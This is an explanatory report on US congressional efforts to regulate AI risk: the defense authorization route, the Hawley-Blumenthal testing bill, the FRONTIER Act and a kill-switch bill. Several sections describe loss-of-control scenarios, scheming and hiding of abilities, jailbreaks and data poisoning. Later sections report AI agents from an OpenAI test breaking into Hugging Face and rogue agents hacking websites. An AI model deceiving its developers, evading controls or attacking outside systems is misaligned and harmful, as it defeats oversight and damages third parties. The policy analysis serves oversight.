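# AI Risk in the US Congress and the Defense Authorization Acts since 2025

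## What is a defense authorization bill, and why use it for AI risk?

The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) is the yearly US law that sets defense policy and authorizes defense spending, but does not provide the money. Congress has passed one for every budget year since fiscal 1962, and members have long used it to settle matters well outside the armed forces, now including AI. On January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump revoked the federal government's main AI safety order. People who worry about advanced AI then looked to Congress for rules that a president could not cancel alone. Some members introduced separate bills to test the most capable models. The defense bill offered another way to pass such rules, which was appealing because ordinary bills rarely succeed.

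### How an ordinary bill becomes law, or doesn't

Any member of Congress can introduce a bill. It goes to a committee with jurisdiction over its subject (in the House, sometimes to several), and the chair decides whether it gets a hearing or a markup, a meeting where members debate the text and vote on amendments. Most bills get neither. Committees receive far more bills than they could pursue in any detail, according to *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025) by the Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research staff. The *Legislative Process* guide from the office of Rep. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, says that most bills die because a committee does not act on them.

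A bill that gets out of committee still needs time on the floor. In the House, majority leaders control that time. They can bring a bill up under a fast procedure that limits debate to 40 minutes, bars floor amendments and requires a two-thirds vote to pass. Or they can have the Rules Committee write a "special rule" for the bill, which then needs only a simple majority. In the Senate, it usually takes 60 of the 100 votes to end debate and, in practice, to start it. Both chambers must then pass identical text, and the president has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto it. All of this has to happen within one two-year Congress. Any bill still pending when the current Congress ends in January 2027 expires.

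A new bill is unlikely to become law. Members introduced 5,069 bills between January 3 and August 31, 2026, and 34 public bills became law, according to the Congressional Record's *Résumé of Congressional Activity* (2026). These figures give only a rough success rate, because some of those laws may have started as bills in 2025 and some of the 2026 bills could still pass. The picture was not very different in 2025, when the session produced 72 public laws, according to the National Archives' *119th Congress* page. Committees stop more measures than any other stage. They sent 518 measures of all kinds to the floor in the first eight months of 2026, while members introduced 6,128.

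However, a bill that fails on its own can still become law as part of another bill. Political scientists call these bills "hitchhikers". In *More Effective Than We Thought*, Casas, Denny and Wilkerson (2020) found that more Senate bills become law as part of House laws than on their own. This suggests that attaching a proposal to a larger bill is close to the normal way of legislating.

### The defense bill's route

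The House and Senate Armed Services Committees write a defense authorization bill every year, so no one has to persuade a committee chair to schedule it. They start from the president's budget request, which is due in early February. The request for fiscal year 2027, which began on October 1, 2026, was late. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026) dates the president's supporting documents to April 3 and the House committee's first drafts to May 26.

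According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) on the NDAA process, each committee then holds hearings with Pentagon leaders and marks up its bill twice, first in subcommittees and then in full committee. At the full committee stage, the chair adds a draft covering everything outside the subcommittees' jurisdictions. The Senate committee does most of this in closed session. Committee markup is probably the easiest stage at which to add an AI provision, because a sympathetic chair can put it straight into the draft, and a committee member who offers it as an amendment has to persuade only a majority of the committee.

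When an amendment or part of the Armed Services Committee's own draft touches another House committee's jurisdiction, Armed Services typically wants a letter from that committee's chair giving up the right to review the bill. A chair who would never have scheduled a stand-alone AI bill can also decline to write the letter. This problem arises for rules on private AI companies, which the commerce committees would regard as theirs, but not for rules on how the Pentagon tests its software.

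On the House floor, the special rule determines which amendments members may offer. It has sometimes allowed hundreds, many of which the House adopts in blocks. The Senate has at times considered more than a hundred, mostly under agreements that any one senator can block. House amendments must address the same subject as the text they change unless the special rule waives that requirement, while the Senate mostly has no such requirement.

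The House and Senate then merge their versions in a negotiation called conference. Traditionally, a committee drawn mainly from the two Armed Services Committees writes a compromise that each chamber can accept or reject but not amend. For fiscal 2022, 2023, 2025 and 2026, the leaders of the Armed Services Committees instead negotiated the text among themselves, without a formal conference committee. They released the fiscal 2026 text on December 8, 2025, as an amendment to S. 1071, an unrelated bill, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA*. Under either method, a small group decides late in the year which provisions stay in the bill. The president then signs or vetoes the whole bill and cannot strike individual sections.

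### What binds and what pays

Some of what people describe as "in the NDAA" is not law. Each Armed Services Committee also publishes a report explaining its version of the bill, and the chambers never debate or amend those reports on the floor. A second Congressional Research Service *Defense Primer* (2025), a guide to reading the bill, explains that the reports often direct a named official to do something by a certain date, such as brief the committee. These directions have no legal force, but officials generally follow them because the same committee will write next year's bill. A committee can therefore get information about AI from the Pentagon without a floor vote or a president's signature. The final compromise also has an explanatory statement, which lists the provisions that the negotiators left out and is therefore a useful place to look for rejected AI proposals.

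A defense authorization act sets up programs and sets rules for how officials may use funds, but the funds come from a separate appropriations bill, written by different committees. The fiscal 2025 act authorized $883.7 billion without giving the Pentagon authority to spend any of it. Congress passed that act in December 2024, yet the military operated for the whole fiscal year under a continuing resolution, a stopgap that mostly extends the previous year's funding. That had never happened before, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*. A defense act can therefore create an AI office or order an AI study and leave the department to find the staff and the money.

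### Why "must-pass"?

The defense authorization bill is called "must-pass" out of habit. Fiscal 2026 was the 65th year in a row with one, though no rule requires Congress to pass it. Congress keeps doing so partly because many of the legal authorities in each act expire when the budget year ends, and because the bill usually includes a pay raise for the troops, which few members want to be seen voting against.

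This changes the bargaining over everything else in the bill. Once a provision is in the final text, opponents can remove it only by defeating the whole bill, including the pay raise, the housing money and several hundred other sections. In December 2024 House Speaker Mike Johnson added a restriction on gender-affirming care for the children of service members. Senator Tammy Baldwin led a group of 21 Democratic senators who tried and failed to strike it. The bill then passed the Senate 85 to 14, and Fung (2024), in *List of Democrats who voted for defense act*, counted only 10 Democrats among the 14 no votes. Most of the other Democrats disliked the provision but voted for the bill.

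The same pressure gives negotiators a reason to drop provisions. They need 60 votes in the Senate, usually from both parties, and a provision that might lose them those votes puts the whole bill at risk. The defense bill therefore suits proposals that many members mildly favor and few strongly oppose much better than it suits proposals with determined opponents, even those a majority would support.

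Congress had more trouble keeping up this habit in 2026. On July 14 Senate Democrats, protesting the war with Iran, blocked the fiscal 2027 bill from reaching the floor. The vote was 50 to 46, short of the 60 needed. CBS News still called the bill "must-pass" in its headline, *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections* (2026). Eight days later the House passed its version by just 216 to 212. The special rule for that vote also provided for attaching the SAVE America Act, a voter-identification bill that had stalled in the Senate, to the defense bill before sending it over. Lee (2026), in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, reports that some House Republicans had held up the defense bill in June because they thought this maneuver was too weak, since the Senate could remove the voting measure.

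The watchdog group POGO (2026) wrote that by September 18 the House and Senate were about to begin conference, possibly with a Senate text that had never been debated on the floor. In mid-November Democrats were still trying to remove a measure on weapons-technology cooperation with Israel (Ioanes, 2026). The bill's AI provisions could not become law until these disputes were settled, though none of them was about AI.

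Advocates still kept using the defense bill. In *The NDAA*, a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) counted nearly two dozen AI provisions in the fiscal 2026 act. They thought the next one might have more, because an election year leaves few other bills to attach provisions to. The Center for American Progress, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026), also asked Congress to put its proposed guardrails in the fiscal 2027 bill. This approach seems sensible even in a bad year for the defense bill, because so few stand-alone bills become law.

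### Two precedents

A larger precedent dates from 1991. As the Soviet Union collapsed, Senators Sam Nunn, a Democrat, and Richard Lugar, a Republican, wanted to spend US defense money on securing and dismantling Soviet nuclear and chemical weapons. Basumallik and colleagues rank the resulting Cooperative Threat Reduction Program among the most successful nonproliferation efforts ever, and point out that it began as a proposed amendment to the defense bill. It is a slightly awkward example of the power of must-pass bills, though, because the money for the Soviet Union was dropped from that year's defense bill during negotiations, and Congress enacted the first Nunn-Lugar program through another bill in December 1991. Later defense acts continued and expanded the program year after year.

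The fiscal 2019 act is a clearer case of a defense act using government purchasing to change what private companies buy. Section 889 barred federal agencies, civilian as well as military, from buying equipment made by the Chinese telecommunications companies Huawei and ZTE, and from contracting with companies that relied on such equipment. Firms that wanted federal business therefore had to remove it from their own systems.

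Section 889 reached far, but it did not stop a company that wanted no federal money from using Huawei equipment. Nunn-Lugar placed no duty on American companies in general either. Neither law is a precedent for imposing duties on AI developers whether or not they sell to the government, which is what many people worried about frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) wanted.

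### What the revoked order had done

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 30, 2023 had come closer to that. An executive order is a president's binding instruction to federal agencies, so to reach companies Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War that lets the government demand information from industry. Any company training a large enough model, or planning to, had to tell the Commerce Department about

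- the training itself and the security around it;
- who owned and held the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and how the company protected them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to draw out dangerous behavior.

The provisional reporting threshold was 10^26 computing operations in training, or 10^23 for a model trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them. The order required only disclosure. A company did not need permission to train or release a model, and an alarming test result did not by itself prevent either.

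Trump revoked the order on his own, but he would have needed both chambers of Congress to repeal a statute. The Commerce Department had set up the US AI Safety Institute in late 2023 to evaluate advanced models. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and presented it as industry's main point of contact with the government for testing. He could change its name and mission without a vote in Congress because the institute had not been written into law.

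### Four different worries

"AI risk" covers several problems that call for different laws. One is misuse, in which an AI system does what its user asks, but the user wants to do harm, for instance by designing a pathogen or breaking into a bank. Testing can show how much a system would help such a user, and access controls can block some of that help.

Another risk is that a rival state might steal an American model, or that American officials might come to depend on a foreign one. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes a provision in the fiscal 2026 act for each. Section 6601 requires the director of the National Security Agency to write guidance on defending AI against theft and sabotage by hostile states. Section 1532 bars the Pentagon from using AI from the Chinese developer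 DeepSeek, among others, but allows case-by-case waivers.

The military's own use of AI raises separate questions about whether the systems are reliable and secure and whether people exercise enough judgment over them, especially where weapons are involved. Section 1512 requires a security policy against threats such as data poisoning (corrupting the data a model learns from) and jailbreaks (inputs that get around a model's safeguards). Section 1533 creates a team to assess the models the Pentagon buys and builds.

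Many AI safety advocates differ from other critics of the technology in worrying about loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot reliably correct or stop it. This can happen without a thief, foreign enemy or malicious user. Of these examples, section 1535 comes closest to addressing this risk. It creates a Pentagon committee to prepare for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual tasks.

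The categories overlap. A thief can misuse a stolen model, and a military system can escape its operators' control. But a safeguard against one danger may do nothing about another. Better security for a model's weights protects them from spies but doesn't change how the model behaves, and a ban on DeepSeek doesn't affect what an American system might do.

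## How would the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act work?

On September 29, 2025, two senators, the Missouri Republican Josh Hawley and the Connecticut Democrat Richard Blumenthal, introduced S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. Unlike section 889 or the Nunn-Lugar program, it would put duties on AI developers whether or not they sell to the government. A company with a large enough model would have to take part in a Department of Energy testing program and give the department what it asks for, and could not lawfully release the model until it did. The bill's stated purpose is to gather evidence that Congress could use to write later rules.

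### Which systems, and which dangers

The bill applies to any "advanced artificial intelligence system", meaning one trained using more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, the single calculations that a chip performs. Biden's order used the same number as its main reporting threshold. A company with 100,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations a second, would perform 4 × 10^19 operations a second in total and pass the threshold after about 29 days of training.

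The bill defines superintelligence as AI that has three abilities, or that someone could easily modify to have them. It can work effectively on its own for long periods, in open-ended settings and toward broad objectives. It can match or exceed people across most domains. And it could change its own functions in ways that might plausibly get around human control. The third requirement makes the category narrower than artificial general intelligence, since a system as capable as a person but unable to alter itself would not qualify. The definition affects what the department must report to Congress, but no company's duties depend on it.

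The bill's "loss-of-control scenario" is much broader. It covers any AI system that

- acts contrary to the instructions or programming of its designers or operators;
- departs from rules they have set;
- changes its operating rules or safety limits without authorization;
- goes beyond the scope they intended;
- pursues goals other than the ones they intended;
- undermines oversight or the means of shutting it down;
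- is otherwise unpredictable in a way that harms humanity.

Several of these items describe ordinary software failures. For example, a chatbot that answers in English after its operator told it to use French has acted contrary to its instructions. Only the item on oversight and shutdown comes close to safety advocates' narrower meaning, in which the operators also can't reliably correct or stop the system.

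The department would test for what the bill calls "adverse AI incidents". These are loss of control, weaponization by a foreign adversary or terrorist group, threats to critical infrastructure, "scheming" (deceiving the people in charge, for instance by hiding abilities), and a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labor markets. Attempts also count as incidents. Testers can look for signs that a model is hiding its abilities, but it is hard to imagine a laboratory test for the erosion of labor markets. The loose wording would matter little to developers, because no penalty depends on whether an incident occurs.

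### One developer's path through the program

If the bill became law, the Energy Secretary would have 90 days to set up the Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program. A company training a model that will pass the threshold would have to take part. This duty would probably apply before the model is finished, because the bill's definition of a developer includes anyone taking steps to start training an advanced system for commercial use.

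The department can then request the model's code, training data and weights, the software that runs it, and detailed information about its architecture and training. Larkfield has to supply whatever is necessary for the program, but only on request. The bill sets no deadline for Larkfield to respond and no limit on how often the department may request more.

The department then tests the model, and some of the tests are classified. Its red teams must have expertise comparable to sophisticated attackers', and their jailbreak attempts must be at least as strong as those the model would probably face in the real world. Where feasible, the department also arranges independent outside assessments and blind evaluations. Larkfield receives a formal report on the risks the testers identified, and the department develops recommendations for containing or reducing them.

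Now suppose that Larkfield refuses to hand over the weights and opens the model to customers on July 1 anyway. The bill defines deployment as giving anyone outside the company access, whether by sale or by open-source release, so this counts. The fine is at least $1 million for each day of the violation, so a 60-day violation would cost at least $60 million. Refusing a request is a violation in itself, even if the company never deploys the model. If a court counted the refusal and the deployment separately, the minimum for those 60 days would be $120 million, but the bill doesn't specify whether they count separately. It also sets no maximum fine and doesn't specify which official would impose it.

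The trade publication Biometric Update, in *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, judged the penalty high enough to stop even the largest companies from treating it as a cost of doing business. That seems optimistic, because a full year at the minimum rate would be $365 million, or about 1.2 percent of what a company with $30 billion in annual revenue takes in. The deterrent effect would depend on how far above the minimum the government was willing to go and how reluctant large companies are to break federal law openly.

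The bar on deployment has no effective date of its own, so it would apparently apply from January 1, even though there might be no program to take part in until April. The bill also has no exemption for models already on the market. Congress would need to fix both problems before passing the bill.

### The plan for permanent oversight

The Secretary has 360 days from enactment, until December 27 in this example, to send Congress a detailed recommendation for permanent federal oversight of advanced AI. If the program takes the full 90 days to open, that leaves 270 days to test models and write the recommendation.

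The plan must summarize the test results, including any signs that systems can copy themselves or automate AI development. Based on those results, it must recommend standards, certification procedures, licensing requirements and a structure for the regulator. The Secretary must also outline how the government could automatically and continuously monitor AI hardware and cloud computing, suggest how rules could keep up as algorithms become more efficient, and consider whether this work needs a new office, a new agency or more money. The plan must assess whether the tested systems could escape human oversight, approach superintelligence or threaten humanity's existence, and give options for any scenario of imminent concern. The Secretary must update the plan at least once a year.

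A separate clause requires the program to develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence if it seems likely to arise, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures". *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025), in the libertarian magazine Reason, called this ominous. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of extinction from superintelligent AI, published a supportive analysis, *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), which took the clause as evidence that the sponsors were serious. But the bill would not give anyone the power to nationalize a company or license a model, and Congress would have to pass another law for either.

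The program ends seven years after enactment unless Congress renews it. The bill sets no separate end date for the duty to participate or the bar on deployment, though no one could participate once the program ended.

### Does a model have to pass?

Several early accounts described an approval system. *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market*, in Nextgov/FCW, reported that no model could reach consumers until it met the bill's safety criteria. Reason wrote that the Energy Department would handle testing and approval.

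The bill sets no safety criteria for a model to meet. To deploy lawfully, a developer must be "in compliance with subsection (a)", which requires it to participate and to hand over requested material. A developer that did both could release a model that had done badly on every test. The announcement from Senator Josh Hawley's office, *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), fits this reading, since it describes a duty to submit product information before deployment. An alarming result would have no more direct effect on a release than it had under Biden's order. Unlike that order, however, the bill would bar a company that refused to cooperate from releasing its model.

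The bill is less clear about whether testing must be finished before a release. The program must "offer" testing, and the bill never defines "participate". A developer might participate just by sending in its material and answering questions, or participation might last until the department has finished testing. In the second case, a slow department could delay a release for months without finding anything wrong. The bill sets no time limit on testing and provides no appeal.

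Reason reported that Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology policy group, called the bill "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI". This overstates what the text says, because no official could reject a model for being dangerous. It is more reasonable as a prediction, since a Secretary who kept sending requests could have much the same effect. Defining participation and setting a deadline for the department would answer most of this objection without weakening the testing.

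### Is computing power the right trigger?

Before training starts, a developer can estimate how much computing a model will need, so it knows whether the law will apply. Regulators can check this estimate more easily than they can measure a model's abilities, and more computing has generally meant a more capable model. Biometric Update acknowledges these advantages but points out that better algorithms can improve a model's abilities without a matching increase in computing, and that some high-risk systems may fall below the computing threshold.

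Biden's order set a lower threshold for biological models, but S. 2938 does not, so a model built to design proteins or viruses could be trained with 10^24 operations and fall outside the program. The definition also doesn't make clear whether the total includes the computing used for later fine-tuning or for a larger model whose outputs the developer used as training data.

The Secretary may propose a new definition, but it takes effect only after a joint resolution approving it becomes law. That normally requires passage by both chambers and the president's signature, so changing the threshold is about as hard as amending the act. The sponsors presumably wanted to stop an agency from expanding its own authority. But the threshold would probably stay at 10^26 for most of the program's seven years, even as training methods changed.

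Timing is another weakness. The MIRI analysis criticizes the bill for not requiring developers to disclose anything before they begin training a model or use it internally. This slightly understates the bill, since its definition of a developer includes companies that are starting a training run, and the department could ask them for information. Unlike Biden's order, however, the bill would not require them to tell the department that the run exists. The bill also defines an advanced system as one that "was trained" above the threshold, so a company could argue that there was no advanced system to ask about during the first 29 days of the run described earlier.

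Testing before release would miss some problems. Daniel Ho of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, quoted in Biometric Update, wants lawmakers to add reporting of harmful events so that the government can learn from what happens after release. S. 2938 defines an adverse AI incident at length but doesn't require anyone to report such incidents.

### Why the Energy Department?

Neither sponsor explained in the statements announcing the bill why it places the program in the Department of Energy. The *Department of Energy AI Act*, a 2024 proposal from Senator Joe Manchin's office, made a case for the department that also fits this program. The department's 17 national laboratories employ more than 40,000 scientists, engineers and researchers, and its agency that maintains the nuclear stockpile runs classified computing systems. Testing whether a model could help someone build a nuclear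 weapon requires people who know how to build one and have clearance to discuss it.

The main alternative to the Energy Department was CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center. In *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026), the Foundation for American Innovation argued that CAISI was a more natural place for the program because it already worked with both the leading developers and the national laboratories. The foundation was criticizing a draft by Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, that contained an Energy Department program with the same name as the one in S. 2938. It also objected that the department would have to build the program in 90 days with no extra money. Both criticisms apply equally to S. 2938, the Hawley-Blumenthal bill. Chemical Facility Security News noted in *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026) that this bill provides no new funding either.

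The funding complaint is strong. Skilled red teams are expensive, and a program without them might delay releases and reveal little. The dispute over where to put the program is partly about whether testing should be compulsory. The foundation likes CAISI's testing because companies agree to it voluntarily, and it says the center's creation settled the debate over a government gatekeeper for AI models. Hawley and Blumenthal want a program that companies can't decline. Congress could avoid the duplication by giving CAISI compulsory powers and letting it borrow the laboratories' experts, but the foundation would presumably object to that too.

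### Delay, trade secrets and China

A model's weights may represent billions of dollars of research and fit on a thumb drive. The Foundation for American Innovation argues that giving the government a copy creates another place to steal them from, and it cites the Energy Department's security record. Intruders got into the department's systems 159 times between 2010 and 2014. Russian intelligence compromised its business networks in the 2020 SolarWinds breach, and in July 2025 foreign hackers breached a Kansas City site that makes most of the non-nuclear parts for American nuclear weapons.

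This is probably the best objection to the bill as written. The bill calls for a secure program and classified tests, but it has no rules on where the department may keep the weights, who may see them or when the department must delete them. Existing law makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose trade secrets, but that offers little protection against a foreign intelligence service. The sponsors' statements introducing the bill don't address the problem. Since the department chooses what to request, it could test models on the companies' own computers and never hold a copy. Congress could also require this in the law.

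The White House was the first to raise the China objection. When Axios broke the news of the bill in *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill*, it noted the administration's warning that regulation could hamper innovation and help China compete. Reason argued that compliance would take time and money that companies could otherwise use to keep America's lead.

Senator Josh Hawley replied to this argument in general terms. He said in his office's announcement that national security, civil liberties and labor protections must not "take a back seat to AI", and Blumenthal said there that companies had rushed unsafe products to market, often without basic testing. Brad Carson, president of the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation, supported them in FedScoop's *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill*, saying that Congress needs to get serious about oversight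 if Silicon Valley is right that AI could surpass human intelligence. These are reasons to accept some delay, but they don't show how long it would be, and the bill doesn't limit it.

Two features of the bill matter for competition with China. First, the bar on deployment applies to any person, so a Chinese company selling a large model in the United States would also have to comply. This would be difficult to enforce. The Foundation for American Innovation points out that suing a Chinese developer with no American presence means going through a slow international procedure, and it praised Blackburn's draft for requiring foreign developers to appoint an agent in the United States. S. 2938 has no such requirement, so American companies would bear most of the burden in practice. Second, companies could keep using an untested model internally, including for research on the next one, as long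 as they kept cooperating with the department. The delay would therefore reduce American companies' sales more than it would slow their technical progress.

### From referral to the push of September 2026

The Senate referred the bill to its Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, although the Energy Department would run the program. The referral was unpromising because neither sponsor sat on the committee. Its chair, Ted Cruz of Texas, was more interested in federal rules that would preempt state AI laws.

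Senator Marsha Blackburn, who sat on the committee and chaired one of its subcommittees, cosponsored the bill in March 2026. Chemical Facility Security News wrote that her influence might be enough to get the bill considered, but predicted industry opposition. That same week, she released the draft that the Foundation for American Innovation attacked. Her office's announcement, *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), listed both the Energy Department program and a legal basis for CAISI among the draft's contents. Neither step led to a committee vote on S. 2938. After she became a cosponsor, the bill tracker LegisLetter's page *S. 2938* still showed the September 2025 referral as the latest action and listed her as the only cosponsor among the committee's 28 members.

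In July 2026 an OpenAI test led to a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hawley called OpenAI's conduct reckless and sent its chief executive, Sam Altman, 16 questions for a subcommittee investigation, according to the IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. In September several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI said publicly that they feared their own products might threaten human survival. Within about a week Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders asking for a vote on their bill. They cited swarms of rogue AI agents breaking into public websites and concluded that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

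The senators were asking for a vote on the old text. Solender's article links to S. 2938 as introduced in 2025 and treats it as an existing proposal that the warnings had revived. It may be confused with a different bill that Hawley announced two weeks later with the Connecticut Democrat Chris Murphy. That bill would make developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking, as Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*. S. 2938 instead concerns testing before any attack occurs.

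The hacking incidents helped the sponsors' case for urgency, but they also exposed the bill's gap over internal use. Its bar on deployment applies only when a developer gives outsiders access, and the Hugging Face attack grew out of one of OpenAI's own tests. The Energy Department might have learned of the danger if it had already been examining the same model, but the bill would not have required OpenAI to wait for the department before running its test. At a hearing that Hawley chaired on September 30, Marius Hobbhahn, founder of the AI evaluation group Apollo Research, recommended mandatory evaluations during development and internal use. S. 2938 would need such a requirement to deal with these cases.

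Blumenthal urged support for the testing bill at the same hearing. The Republicans on the panel were mostly closer to Trump's position, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). Joni Ernst of Iowa said the country must keep innovating and not fall behind China, and Rick Scott of Florida also stressed staying competitive. The day before, AI executives had signed safety commitments at the White House that Trump called "morally binding". Andy Kim of New Jersey, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, answered that voluntary commitments would not be enough.

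The House was no more receptive. Speaker Mike Johnson had already signaled that it would not act on AI before a six-week recess that ran past the November election, Solender reported. Trump had also dismissed the idea of AI taking over the world as a hoax. At the end of September, S. 2938 still had not received a vote, and it would expire with this Congress in little more than three months.

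## Which AI safety bills followed in 2026, and why has none become law?

While S. 2938 remained in a Senate committee, two House members worked on a bill that relied on private auditors instead of government testers. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, wanted federal rules for AI developers to replace state ones, and he spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept that before Lori Trahan of Massachusetts agreed. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) reports that she came to support the bill because of the hacking abilities of Mythos, a new Anthropic model. On June 4, 2026, the two released the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act as a discussion draft, which sponsors publish for comment before introducing a bill. Two more members of each party joined them.

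### The June draft

Under the draft, each large developer would hire an "independent verification organization", a private auditor licensed by CAISI. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan sets the revenue threshold for a large developer at $500 million. These developers would have to publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks, protect their model weights and decide whether to deploy a model, including to their own staff. The auditor would check whether the developer followed its framework and whether the framework was adequate.

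Developers would have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to CAISI, or 24 hours if someone was in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Fines could reach $1 million a day, which is the minimum in S. 2938. The draft would also have given CAISI the legal basis it lacked and authorized $100 million a year for it from 2027 to 2029.

In return, the draft would have preempted for three years state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, but not laws on their use or deployment. Trahan's office said this would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) noted that the bill does not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it. The effect was confusing enough that the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation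 bill* said the draft would not override those laws at all.

In *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, a release from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, Rep. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, argued for preemption on the grounds that fifty different state laws would make it harder for American companies to compete with China and would do little for consumers. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) called preemption a "generational mistake" because it would turn today's minimum into a federal maximum while the technology was still changing fast. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, another safety group, liked the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control but thought it offered too little to justify overriding state laws.

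Carson's objection is the stronger one. The draft's federal duties dealt with dangers its sponsors could already describe, but its ban on state laws about AI development would also have covered dangers nobody had noticed yet. The ban's three-year limit reduced this problem but did not remove it, since Congress could extend the ban. The law firm ArentFox Schiff wrote in *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* that many observers did not expect the draft to get out of committee, given opposition from some companies and members of Congress.

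### From draft to FRONTIER Act

The same six members introduced a shorter bill, H.R. 9925, on July 23. They called it the FRONTIER Act and left out most of the June draft's other subjects, such as job forecasts, AI lessons in schools and the cooling of data centers. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would run the system. A second *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office describes three tiers of developer, each of which also has the duties of the tiers below it:

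- Any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report on the model when it deploys it, and must report critical safety incidents.
- A large developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, must also register, publish a framework and pay for a yearly audit of whether it follows that framework.
- A very large developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending over the same period, must also keep a licensed verification organization that continually assesses whether its precautions are adequate.

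A company has to pass both the revenue test and the spending test to reach a higher tier. A laboratory that spent $10 billion on research and sold almost nothing would stay in the lowest tier, however dangerous its models were.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines "adequate" as enough mitigation that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. A very useful model could therefore lawfully be riskier than a less useful one. This is a reasonable principle, but nobody can reliably estimate the chance that a model escapes control, so the verification organizations would have a lot of discretion.

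Four kinds of event count as a critical safety incident: unauthorized access to, modification of, or removal of a model's weights; harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized; loss of control of the model; and the model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong post, points out that three of the four don't require actual harm, and says the new bill also cut the reporting deadline from 15 days to 72 hours.

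The power to act on these reports is narrower, because the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model only after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines this as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, so the Secretary could hold back a model for about four and a half months before having to make a new finding. Violating an order would cost up to $10 million a day. The orders could cover a model's development and internal use as well as its release, which closes the biggest gap in S. 2938. No federal official could restrict a model on these grounds in any other way, so the bill would have limited the administration as well as the companies.

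A less noticed weakness of the bill is that the Under Secretary may raise the thresholds for computing, revenue and spending but not lower them. As under S. 2938, Congress would have to vote to extend the rules to models trained with less computing.

FRONTIER's bar on state laws would have been narrower than the June draft's, covering only new obligations on transparency, auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic AI risks. But it would probably have lasted longer, since the sponsors' summary lists no end date and the June draft's bar would have lapsed after three years.

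### What the Hugging Face break-in changed

The sponsors introduced FRONTIER in the same week that the public learned of OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face. Houchin cited the incident in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Obernolte's office, and said such events shouldn't "stay behind closed doors". Rep. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, called the situation a "four-alarm fire" and the bill imperfect. The bill had grown out of the June draft, and its text is time-stamped July 22, so the break-in probably gave the sponsors a better argument without changing the text much.

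Democrat Ted Lieu of California and Republican Nathaniel Moran of Texas responded with the AI Kill Switch Act, introduced the same day as FRONTIER. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to Lieu's office in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). It would also let the government order a shutdown or restrictions, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*.

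A month later, Subramanyam asked for a committee markup in September and for new language on containment in FRONTIER itself, according to *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026). Containment here presumably means keeping a model that is still being tested from reaching outside systems. The July text would have required OpenAI to report a loss of control and to cover internal use in its framework, but it didn't specify how securely a company must isolate a model. Subramanyam's request was sensible because a company could have complied fully and still had an insecure test environment, unless its auditors noticed.

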